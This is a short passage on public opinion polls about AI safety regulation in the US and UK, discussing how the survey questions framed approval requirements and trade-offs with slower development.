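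Opinion polls show broad support for mandatory safety rules. In 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to run safety tests. In a January 2025 YouGov poll commissioned by ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter AI laws, 87% of British adults supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

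The British question describes a demanding approval requirement, since no developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use. Neither poll included a choice between a 30-day wait, an approval requirement and a recall power. The American question mentioned slower development, but people might answer differently if they had to give up a particular product for several months. Both polls came before the break-ins and withdrawn launches of 2026.
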